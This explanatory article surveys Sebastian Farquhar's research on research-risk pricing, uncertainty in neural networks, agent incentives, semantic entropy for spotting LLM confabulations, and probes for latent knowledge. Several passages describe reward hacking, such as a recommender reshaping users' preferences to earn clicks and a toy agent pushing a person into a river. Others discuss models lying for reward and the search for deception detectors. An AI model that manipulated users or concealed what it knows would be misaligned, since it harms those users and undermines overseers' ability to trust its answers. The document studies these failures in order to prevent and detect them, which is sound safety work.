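# Sebastian Farquhar on hallucination detection, latent knowledge and myopic optimization

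## Early work on risk, uncertainty and incentives, to 2022

Sebastian Farquhar is a research scientist on the AGI Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do most of the intellectual work that people do. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, has a profile titled *Sebastian Farquhar* in which he says his main professional goal is "to reduce the expected harm of catastrophically bad outcomes from ...". Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Nearly all of his research is joint work.

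Farquhar took a master's degree in physics and philosophy at Oxford and then worked in technology policy, social entrepreneurship and strategy consulting, according to the page *Sebastian Farquhar* on the website of OATML, Yarin Gal's machine learning group at Oxford. In 2016 he was director of the Global Priorities Project, a policy group within the Centre for Effective Altruism. He joined OATML in 2017 and wrote his doctoral thesis there under Gal. He has worked on DeepMind's safety team since 2022. His later work includes semantic entropy, a way to detect some false answers from language models, and MONA, a training method meant to prevent some kinds of cheating by AI agents.

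### Pricing the risks of research

In 2012 several research groups reported strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. Supporters said the experiments would improve disease surveillance and vaccines, but opponents feared that an accident or deliberate misuse could start the kind of pandemic the work was meant to prevent. The US government paused public funding for such research and commissioned a review from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Gryphon quantified the risk of accidents but not the benefits, so funders had no common scale for comparing them.

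In *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016) proposed including an independent estimate of a project's expected damage in its budget, next to salaries and equipment. Funders already compare projects with vague benefits when they award grants, but they lack a figure for the externality, the cost that a project imposes on people who have no say in it. Under the proposal, reviewers would still judge scientific merit against cost, but the cost would include the expected damage.

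One way to put a price on the risks of research is through liability. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) gives the example of a 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak at Pirbright in England, which began with badly maintained drainage. Prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any particular party had been negligent, so the government, farmers and consumers bore the costs. Under strict liability, a laboratory would owe damages even without negligence, but it could not pay more than it owns. Lawyers call a defendant in this position "judgment-proof". The paper therefore proposes compulsory insurance, because an insurer can pay the larger sum and would set the premium accordingly.

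As a hypothetical example, suppose a one-year experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident that does £5 billion of damage. The expected cost to the public is £500,000. A university with £200 million in assets can lose no more than that amount, so its own expected loss is only £20,000. An insurer covering the full damage would have to charge at least £500,000. If the experiment itself costs £1 million, the funder would have to pay at least £1.5 million in total, so a safer project of equal merit at £1.2 million would be better value. The university would also have a reason to spend £100,000 on equipment that halves the chance of an accident, because the premium would fall by £250,000.

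The main practical objection is that insurers may refuse to sell the cover. A severe pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people, and no reinsurer could pay for that. The risk is also hard to model, and there would be few customers to cover the cost of doing so. Farquhar and colleagues suggest subsidising the models and capping liability at a fixed sum for the whole industry. A cap makes the insurance easier to sell, but it leaves out the worst outcomes, which are the reason for the proposal. They acknowledge a similar difficulty with the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 US law on nuclear liability, because protecting operators from costs above the insurable level can encourage them to take too much risk.

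Alternatively, a public body could estimate the risk and charge laboratories directly, without involving insurers. This would also cover deliberate misuse of published results, where a court would struggle to trace the harm to one laboratory. But a public assessor has no profit motive to get the figure right, and laboratories and others with a stake could put pressure on it. The 2016 paper did not choose between the two routes.

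Farquhar also co-wrote *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), a broader survey of events that would kill about a tenth of the world's population or have a comparable impact. Gizmodo Australia quoted this definition in its coverage.

### Uncertainty in neural networks

At Oxford, Farquhar turned to a more technical problem: how a machine learning system can indicate when its answer is unreliable. A neural network computes its answers using a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Ordinary training settles on a single set of weights. Bayesian deep learning tries to estimate a probability for every possible set. It begins with a prior distribution over the weights and uses the training data to update this to a posterior distribution, by Bayes' rule:

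p(weights | data) ∝ p(data | weights) × p(weights)

The method predicts by averaging the answers from all the sets of weights, each counted according to its posterior probability. If the plausible sets agree on an answer, the data were enough to determine it; otherwise, more data would help.

Researchers cannot compute this posterior exactly for a large network, so they approximate it. In his doctoral thesis, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, Farquhar (2022) asks what makes one approximation better than another. He proposes judging an approximation by its results on tasks that need some particular Bayesian ability. He points out that the classic arguments for Bayesian reasoning, which start from axioms of rationality, give no way to rank approximations because they count any departure from the rules as irrational, and every practical method departs from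 them. Researchers also cannot rank methods by how severe their assumptions look. Many methods make the seemingly drastic assumption that each weight is independent of the others, but the thesis shows that, under mild conditions, a network with three sufficiently wide layers can still represent arbitrary distributions over its predictions.

One such task is active learning. Labels are often expensive, as in medical imaging, where an expert has to examine each picture. An active learning algorithm therefore selects, from a large pool of unlabelled examples, the ones whose labels should be most informative. Because the examples are chosen this way, they aren't typical of the pool. Models are trained to minimise their average loss, a measure of how wrong they are on each example. If the algorithm favours hard examples, the average loss on the chosen ones is higher than the average over the whole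 pool, so training minimises the wrong quantity.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, correct this by giving each chosen example a weight. (These weights are separate from the weights inside the network.) Suppose the pool has N examples, the algorithm will choose M of them, and it picked the m-th one with probability q. The weight on that example's loss is

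v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

The term N − m + 1 is the number of examples still in the pool at that step. If the algorithm picks at random, q equals 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. The weight is below 1 for an example that the algorithm was more likely to pick than under random selection, and above 1 for one it was less likely to pick.

A small example, again with invented numbers, shows why this works. A pool has four examples with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, so the true average is 2. The algorithm picks one example, choosing the hard one with probability 0.4 and each easy one with probability 0.2. The expected loss of the pick is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6, which is too high. With a single pick, the weight formula reduces to 1/(Nq), so an easy example gets a weight of 1.25 and the hard one 0.625. The expected weighted loss is then 0.6 × 1.25 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.625 × 5 = 2,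 which is correct. The correction works only if every example in the pool has some chance of being picked, so an algorithm that always takes the top-ranked example must add some randomness.

In experiments with linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, the corrected weights gave better models from fewer labels. Less expectedly, in Bayesian neural networks trained on small images of digits and clothing, the weights also removed the bias from the loss estimate, but the resulting models were no better and often slightly worse. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A flexible network fits its training examples more closely than new ones, so its training loss underestimates its loss on new data. Active learning pushes the estimate up, partly cancelling this error, so removing only the active learning bias can make the total error larger. The correction is therefore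 most useful for simple models, or for testing a model after training.

Farquhar's other work on uncertainty also dealt with how researchers test their methods. In *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, Farquhar and Gal (2018) examined networks that learn a series of tasks without keeping the old data. They argued that standard tests overstated the performance of one popular family of methods, none of which had yet succeeded in a test that met five basic conditions of realistic use. In *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) built a benchmark from photographs of retinas, in which a model should refer a patient to an expert when its diagnosis is uncertain. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) separated four meanings of "out-of-distribution", a loose term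 for data unlike the training data, because progress on one kind may not carry over to the others.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) later questioned how far a model's uncertainty can help with unfamiliar data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, they argue that a classifier trained only on familiar classes cannot be expected to recognise inputs from outside them. For example, a network trained only to sort cats from dogs may confidently label an image of something else as one of the two.

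### Removing an agent's incentive to manipulate

Farquhar's work on incentives concerns systems that do harm because doing so is rewarded, unlike an uncertain model that gives a wrong answer by mistake. The work is set in reinforcement learning (RL), which trains an agent, here a program that takes actions. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical reward. Training makes actions that lead to higher reward more likely. The designer chooses the reward, which rarely covers everything that matters. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward but that the designer would not want if they understood it.

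A system that recommends articles and receives a reward for each click can get clicks by showing people what they already like, or by gradually changing their tastes so that their clicks become easier to predict.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, showed how to look for this kind of problem before building the system. A causal influence diagram is a graph with nodes for the agent's decision, its reward, and the things in between. An arrow means that one node directly affects another. In the recommender's diagram, arrows run from the choice of article to the user's opinions and to the clicks, and from the opinions to the clicks.

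An agent has a control incentive on a variable if it could gain reward by controlling that variable. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, make this precise with a thought experiment in which the decision changes the variable X and that change carries through to the reward, but every other effect of the decision is blocked. There is a control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy (rule for choosing actions), the expected reward differs from what it would otherwise have been. They prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through X, to the reward.

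If there is no such path, either the decision cannot change X or X cannot change the reward, so acting through X gains nothing. To prove the converse, they show how to construct, for any diagram with such a path, a case in which the incentive exists. The test therefore rules out the incentive when the path is absent, but when the path is present, the diagram alone cannot show how strong the incentive is.

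The recommender fails the test because there is a path from articles through the user's opinions to clicks. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original tastes. Changing the user's opinions then has no effect on the reward.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, develop this idea into a general method. They call a part of the agent's environment "delicate" if it meets two conditions:

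- it is subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for it
- it is manipulable, meaning that deliberate action can easily do harm through it.

A user's preferences are a good example of a subtle part of the environment. Few designers would want to specify which preferences people should have, and a recommender that tried to change them could do damage. Other parts can be subtle for different reasons. For example, the law may forbid a reward that depends on a market price, because an agent pursuing it would be manipulating the market.

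The method leaves the delicate part out of the reward calculation as a route to gain. In outline, the designer:

1. chooses a default action, which stands for what would have happened without the agent's deliberate choice
2. forecasts how the delicate part would develop after the default action
3. works out the effects of a candidate action on everything else, while holding the delicate part to that forecast
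4. trains the agent on the reward that results.

Let a be the candidate action, ā the default action and Z the delicate part. Ordinary training maximises the reward U(a, Z after a). The path-specific objective is U(a, Z after ā), apart from a constant that does not affect the choice. The forecast of Z must not depend on a, even indirectly. This amounts to deleting every arrow through which the agent's actions reach Z, so no path runs from those actions through Z to the reward and, by the test above, there is no control incentive.

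In an example with invented numbers, the recommender's user clicks on a cooking article with probability 0.6 and on an angry political article with probability 0.5. Seeing the political article today raises the chance that they click on another tomorrow to 0.9, while the cooking article changes nothing. The designer treats the user's preferences as delicate and holds them at today's values.

| Articles shown over two days | Expected clicks | Path-specific reward |
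|---|---|---|
| Cooking, then cooking | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Political, then political | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |

Showing one article of each kind scores 1.1 in both columns. An agent trained on clicks learns to show the political articles, because the loss today leads to a larger gain tomorrow. The path-specific objective does not count that gain, so an agent trained on it shows the cooking articles.

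The path-specific agent can still respond to the delicate part when it changes for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which a person blocks the short path to an ice cream. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects a reward of 10, while the path-specific agent takes the long way round for a reward of 1. If the person has already fallen in by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short path. Unlike penalties on any change to the surroundings, the method aims only to keep the agent from using the person's position as a means to its reward.

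They also tested the method on a simulated recommender that David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike had built, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click become more loyal to the platform, and all users become more interested in whatever they see. The designers treated preferences as delicate but allowed the system to influence loyalty, reasoning that a good service may try to keep its users. They tried three ways to forecast preferences: simulating a random recommender, assuming a slow natural drift, and freezing preferences at their starting values. All three slowed the change in users' preferences by similar amounts, without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and none added more than 15% to the training time.

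Preferences still drifted, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. Even a recommender that chose articles entirely at random changed their preferences somewhat. An accurate recommender changed them faster, with or without an incentive to do so, because it showed the same topics more often. An agent with no incentive to influence something can still influence it by accident. In the example above, suppose the user instead clicks on the political article with probability 0.7 today. The path-specific reward for showing it on both days is then 1.4, against 1.2 for cooking, so the agent shows it and the user's tastes shift anyway.

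The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. A single counterexample can show that something is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove stability. They hypothesize that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions, though the users in their own simulation lack this resistance to influence. They also point out that several earlier proposals, including the frozen model of a user's tastes, are special cases of their method and rely on the same assumption without stating it.

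The other main limit is that the method needs a causal model. The designer has to know what affects what, decide where one variable ends and another begins, and observe the delicate part well enough to forecast it, which is hard for something like a belief. Experiments alone cannot supply the values needed to compute the objective, except for effects within a single time step. The objective depends on what would happen if the agent took one action while the user's preferences developed as though it had taken another, and no experiment can produce both conditions at once. A simulator can, so the method works best when a good one is available.

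A modeller can also make a more basic mistake in a diagram by marking the wrong thing as the agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which Farquhar co-wrote, defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects, and gives algorithms for finding agents from experimental data. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) argues that the method can find an agent in one of two descriptions of essentially the same causal model but not in the other, and proposes a continuous measure instead of a yes-or-no answer.

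## Detecting hallucinations with semantic entropy, from 2023

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text. It produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and a program usually picks one partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. LLMs often produce fluent but false statements, commonly called hallucinations.

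In Bayesian deep learning, disagreement between plausible sets of weights is a sign that the network lacks information. Farquhar and his colleagues at Oxford applied a similar idea to LLMs, but they compared a single model's repeated answers to the same question. If the answers disagree, the model is probably making them up, though it is hard to decide what counts as disagreement.

### Counting meanings instead of wordings

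The standard measure of spread is entropy. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

entropy = −Σ p log p

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is in units called nats. It is 0 when one answer is certain and highest when all the answers are equally likely.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, pointed out that entropy over word sequences counts paraphrases as disagreement. For example, a model asked for the capital of France might answer "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats, the same as if the second answer were "Rome". Merging the two answers that mean Paris leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.33. Kuhn and colleagues call the entropy over meanings "semantic entropy".

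Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024) and narrowed its target to confabulations. These are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. A model can also be wrong because it learned a common misconception from its training data, because it lies in pursuit of a reward, or because its reasoning is systematically faulty. These errors can produce the same false sentence as a confabulation, but they have different causes, and the answer need not change with the seed.

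Researchers do not all use "confabulation" this way. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines it in nearly the opposite way, as a wrong answer that the model gives, without expressing uncertainty, to every rewording of the question.

The method has four steps:

1. Sample about ten answers to the question from the same model.
2. Group the answers into clusters that share a meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that if either is true, the other must be too.
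3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster c, and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1. This gives P(c).
4. Compute the semantic entropy, SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c).

Another language model judges entailment, taking the question into account. "Paris" alone is not a statement, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris". Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a relatively small model trained to recognise entailment. In a check of 300 answers, its judgments matched their own 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. For most of the *Nature* experiments, the researchers used GPT-3.5 instead.

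The probability of a sentence is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks as the sentence gets longer. The method uses the average log-probability per token so that long answers don't look uncertain merely because of their length. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this adjustment has little theoretical justification, although it has had some success in practice.

A discrete version of the method does not use token probabilities, which some companies do not reveal. It estimates P(c) as the share of sampled answers that fall in cluster c.

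For example, sotorasib is a cancer drug that targets a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that sometimes names this target correctly and sometimes answers G12D. Suppose, with invented counts, that ten samples all have different wordings, but six mean G12C and four mean G12D. The discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4) ≈ 0.67 nats

If each of the ten wordings counts as a different answer, the entropy is log 10, or about 2.30. It would still be 2.30 if all ten meant G12C, but the semantic entropy would then be 0.

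The estimator changed between the two papers. The 2023 formula averaged −log P(c) over the clusters with equal weight, so a rare answer counted as much as a common one. For the two clusters in the Paris example, it gives 1.20 nats instead of 0.33. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, objected that such an average needs samples drawn directly from the distribution over meanings, while an LLM generates only sentences. They weighted each cluster by its probability and got better results.

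The *Nature* paper also weights the clusters. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, OATML's blog post about the paper, the researchers report that the weighting worked much better and that bugs in their earlier code had made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been.

### The *Nature* experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested six 2023 models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with between 7 and 70 billion weights. They used five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school mathematics, for a total of 30 combinations of model and task. For each question, they had the model generate one answer with very little randomness and had GPT-4 compare it with a reference answer. They then measured how well the semantic entropy of ten more sampled answers predicted whether the first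 answer was wrong.

Their main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect method scores 1 and a useless one scores 0.5.

| Method | How it scores an answer | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread of sampled answers over meanings | 0.790 |
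| P(True) | The model's own probability that the answer is true, after it sees the sampled alternatives and some solved examples | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Spread of sampled answers over wordings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's final activations to predict correctness | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes, and the discrete version did about as well. Embedding regression performed worse when its training questions came from a different dataset, a problem semantic entropy avoids because it needs no labelled examples. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues suggested it might become more competitive for very capable models.

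The scores measure how well a method finds wrong answers of every kind, but semantic entropy is designed to find only confabulations, which are arbitrary wrong answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard its score as a lower bound on how well it detects them. They also note that embedding regression did worse than semantic entropy even though it can learn to spot other kinds of error, and they infer that confabulations are a principal category of error. However, the researchers withheld the source texts that came with some of the questions, because the models would otherwise have been too accurate to study, so the results cannot show how common confabulation is when a model is given the relevant document.

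For longer answers, Farquhar and colleagues checked each claim separately, because a model that writes the same biography twice may mention the person's family the first time and their profession the second without being uncertain about either. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and split the text into 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, an LLM wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The researchers added the original claim to each set of answers, calculated the set's semantic entropy, and averaged the six results to score the claim.

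This worked better overall than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true, and better than a version of P(True). The claims that remained were most accurate with semantic entropy until the user had discarded the most suspect 20%, at which point P(True) did slightly better. That matters to a cautious user, because even a perfect detector would have to discard 30% of the claims to remove all the false ones, but the sample is too small to make much of such a narrow difference. Farquhar and colleagues say that most of the procedure's errors came from badly targeted questions.

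### Errors that do not vary

In *Major research into 'hallucinating' generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, the University of Oxford's press release about the *Nature* paper, Farquhar stressed that the method will not catch consistent mistakes. He considers AI most dangerous when its harmful behaviour is "confident and systematic". According to the OATML blog post, semantic entropy will also miss deliberate deception.

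*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) gives an example. When asked "What is a third divided by a half?", a model repeatedly treated "a third" as 3 and calculated 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6. The right answer is two-thirds, but the semantic entropy was 0.

Aichberger and colleagues explain the limit by dividing uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of answers from one model, which is what semantic entropy measures. Epistemic uncertainty is how much other models that fit the same training data would differ from that model. Bayesian methods try to estimate the epistemic part, which is very hard for a network with billions of weights. *Semantic Energy* (2025) makes a similar criticism. It proposes a score based on the raw numbers from which a model calculates its token probabilities, because the probabilities show only how likely one answer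 is compared with the model's other answers.

How much this limit matters in practice depends on how many errors are consistent. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) used semantic entropy, among other measures, to identify cases in which models were certain of a wrong answer despite knowing the right one. In one model, such cases were more common when the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, was lower.

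Other errors can show up as disagreement among sampled answers. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined nine Qwen and Llama models at the point where each settled on its answer. In 16% to 47% of hallucinated outputs, depending on the model, the correct concept still had a probability of at least 0.2. If that probability carried over to whole answers, ten samples would include the right one at least once about 89% of the time, and semantic entropy could detect the disagreement. The other hallucinations may also have involved inconsistent answers, since a model can spread its answers over several wrong ones.

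In a long answer, a model may build on a false statement it has already written, so an arbitrary error can become a consistent one. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured the semantic entropy of false claims in long answers by four Qwen3 models. On average, it was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. There were also nearly four times as many of these later claims. Chakrabarti concludes that semantic entropy "goes blind" in such cases, but that overstates a fall of about a third. The comparison also covers only false claims, so it cannot show how well semantic entropy still separates them from true ones.

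### Clustering, sampling and cost

Semantic entropy also depends on judgments about which answers match. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples said 1998 and others said 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in different clusters and wrongly flagged a confabulation. The method can also wrongly group different answers together. In an example from the OATML blog post, it treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames. The post recommends checking real examples before relying on the method.

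Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, criticise the clustering procedure. To save time, the algorithm compares each new answer with only one member of each existing cluster. This is safe if sameness of meaning is transitive, but an imperfect judge may match A with B and B with C, but not A with C. The entropy then depends on which answer comes first. It is 0.64 nats if A does, because C gets its own cluster, and 0 if B does, because all three share one. Li and Du let each answer belong partly to several clusters, and they report more stable estimates, particularly from small samples.

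Ten samples may also miss an answer that the model would give fairly often. Aichberger and colleagues search for such answers deliberately, by finding the words that matter most to the meaning of a first answer and replacing them with likely alternatives. In a sentence about who proposed the theory of relativity, replacing "Einstein" changes the meaning, while replacing "proposed" with "introduced" does not. The method then corrects for favouring unusual answers, much as Farquhar's earlier work corrected for favouring informative examples in active learning. It outperformed ordinary sampling on question-answering tasks.

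The OATML blog post estimates that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as a plain answer. Long texts take more computation, because the biography procedure needs 18 new answers for every claim. *SeSE* (2025), which proposes a rival measure, also notes that semantic entropy needs extra assumptions for long text.

Training a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, can reduce the computation needed. Kossen and colleagues, without Farquhar, introduced semantic entropy probes in 2024. These learn to predict semantic entropy from the activations, so a user does not have to sample and compare several answers each time. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) says the probes are meant to reduce computation while keeping the quality of detection, and notes that newer probes extend the approach to long answers. A probe that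 predicts semantic entropy perfectly would still miss errors that the model makes consistently.

A comparison that takes less computation may sometimes be enough. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested detectors on two models with about 3 billion weights, small enough to run on a personal device. On the Llama model, a simple measure of word overlap between answers scored an AUROC of 0.836, against 0.691 for semantic entropy. On the Qwen model, word overlap scored 0.873 and semantic entropy 0.892. The models answered only 12 and 5 of the 200 trivia questions correctly, so the margins of error are wide and neither difference is reliable. Trivia answers are also short, which leaves less room for paraphrase.

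### Asking the model directly

Asking a model how confident it is takes less computation than semantic entropy, and P(True) improved with model size, which suggested that it might eventually work equally well. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, tested both approaches on three sizes of GPT-4.1. They asked the model for the probability that its answer was correct, without giving it the sampled alternatives and solved examples that P(True) used in the *Nature* paper. They compared this with the best of three methods, including semantic entropy, that use the meanings of 20 extra samples. The table gives AUROC for the smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, and for the full model.

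| Questions | Asking, nano | Asking, full | Best meaning-based method, nano | Best meaning-based method, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonSense QA (multiple choice) | 0.626 | 0.743 | 0.693 | 0.645 |
| SciQ (multiple choice) | 0.769 | 0.895 | 0.719 | 0.653 |
| Natural Questions (free-form) | 0.734 | 0.715 | 0.751 | 0.709 |
| SimpleQA (free-form) | 0.644 | 0.632 | 0.725 | 0.769 |

Asking a model to judge its own answers worked better with a larger model only on multiple-choice questions, where it clearly beat the meaning-based methods on the full model. Size did not help on free-form questions, which semantic entropy was designed for. On the full model, the two approaches scored almost equally on Natural Questions, while the meaning-based methods were well ahead on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. The meaning-based score is the best of three methods, which gives that side an advantage,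 so the near tie may make semantic entropy look better than it is.

Mbacke and colleagues got still better results on the full model by training a simple classifier on the meaning-based scores and on whether the model had answered similar questions correctly. The classifier reached 0.774 on Natural Questions and 0.782 on SimpleQA but, unlike semantic entropy, it needs a set of labelled questions for each task.

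Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer, so each extra sample takes a lot of computation. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open models on 17 tasks, most of them multiple choice. They compared the models' stated confidence with how many samples agreed with the majority answer, a simpler signal than semantic entropy. With eight samples, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.81 in mathematics, 0.78 in other sciences and 0.73 in the humanities, compared with 0.79, 0.76 and 0.71 for agreement. Agreement did better on some tasks, including law. Averaging the two signals from two samples gave 0.84, 0.80 and 0.75, better than either signal alone with eight.

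AUROC measures only how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. A user may also want confidence scores to be calibrated, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other commercial models on three sets of free-form questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the share in the most common group as the confidence score. This score was better calibrated than the models' stated confidence in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set.

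On SimpleQA, Claude's most common answer accounted for 83.5% of its samples on average but was right only 48.2% of the time. Claude's stated confidence was closer to its accuracy. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the average gap between agreement among samples and accuracy was at least 44 percentage points for every model. The models often repeated the same wrong answer, the kind of error Farquhar had warned semantic entropy would miss.

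Training can also change how useful a model's stated confidence is. Ordinary reinforcement learning often makes models overconfident, so *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes rewarding them for calibration as well as correctness. Earlier studies it reviews disagree about whether longer reasoning increases or reduces overconfidence.

Most of these methods score the answer to a single question, but people increasingly use LLMs as agents that take many steps and call other software. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out that an early mistake can affect everything that follows, and that a confidence score at the end comes too late to prevent that. In their experiments on tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the current step number alone.

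## Why consistency does not reveal what a model knows, from 2023

Semantic entropy cannot detect a false answer that a model gives every time, but the model may still encode the information needed to answer correctly. For example, a model trained to please human raters can learn to write falsehoods that the raters don't notice, even if it encodes the right answer. Latent knowledge is information that a model encodes but may not report. If researchers could read it, they could compare it with the model's answers and catch dishonest ones. Varma (2024) points out in the talk *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that asking the model is not enough, because researchers would still need another way to check its reply.

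One option is to train a probe on the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Given enough statements labelled true or false, a probe can often learn to tell the two apart. But people have to supply the labels, and they can't do that for questions only the model can answer, where a probe would be most useful. The labels also record what people believe, so the probe may learn to predict human opinion instead of the model's knowledge.

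### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to train a probe without labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and one of them must be. They expected few other features (properties of the text that a model encodes in its activations) to behave this way. The method has four steps:

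1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Without this normalisation, the probe could simply learn which word comes last.
4. Train a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a probability between 0 and 1 that the text is true.

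Call the two texts x⁺ and x⁻, and the probe's probabilities p(x⁺) and p(x⁻). Training minimises the average over all pairs of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add to one. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also make it zero without learning anything, so the second term favors confident answers by pushing one of the two probabilities towards zero. For example, if the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04.

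To answer a question, the probe averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which gives 0.85 here, and compares the result with 0.5. The loss does not determine which side of 0.5 means "yes", so Burns and colleagues chose the side that gave the higher test accuracy.

CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one label, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. CCS was also about half as sensitive to the wording of the prompt. A probe trained on one task often worked on another, even when the two tasks used different words for their answers.

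In one test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. Most models were largely unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS applied to the same model stayed above 80%. This suggested that CCS could recover information missing from a model's answers. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect on UnifiedQA, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. Burns and colleagues did not test models that were actively lying.

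They also tried a simpler method, principal component analysis (PCA), which does not use the consistency loss. PCA finds the direction in which data vary most. When they applied it to the differences between the two activations in each pair, it was right 70.1% of the time, almost as often as CCS.

### Two theorems about the loss

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues showed that the CCS loss cannot distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of the questions. They had hoped to build a deception detector with CCS.

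Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as 1 if the question mentions an animal. Theorem 1 states that a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has the lowest possible loss. Substituting these values gives:

- consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0
- confidence: min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because one of the two is always 0
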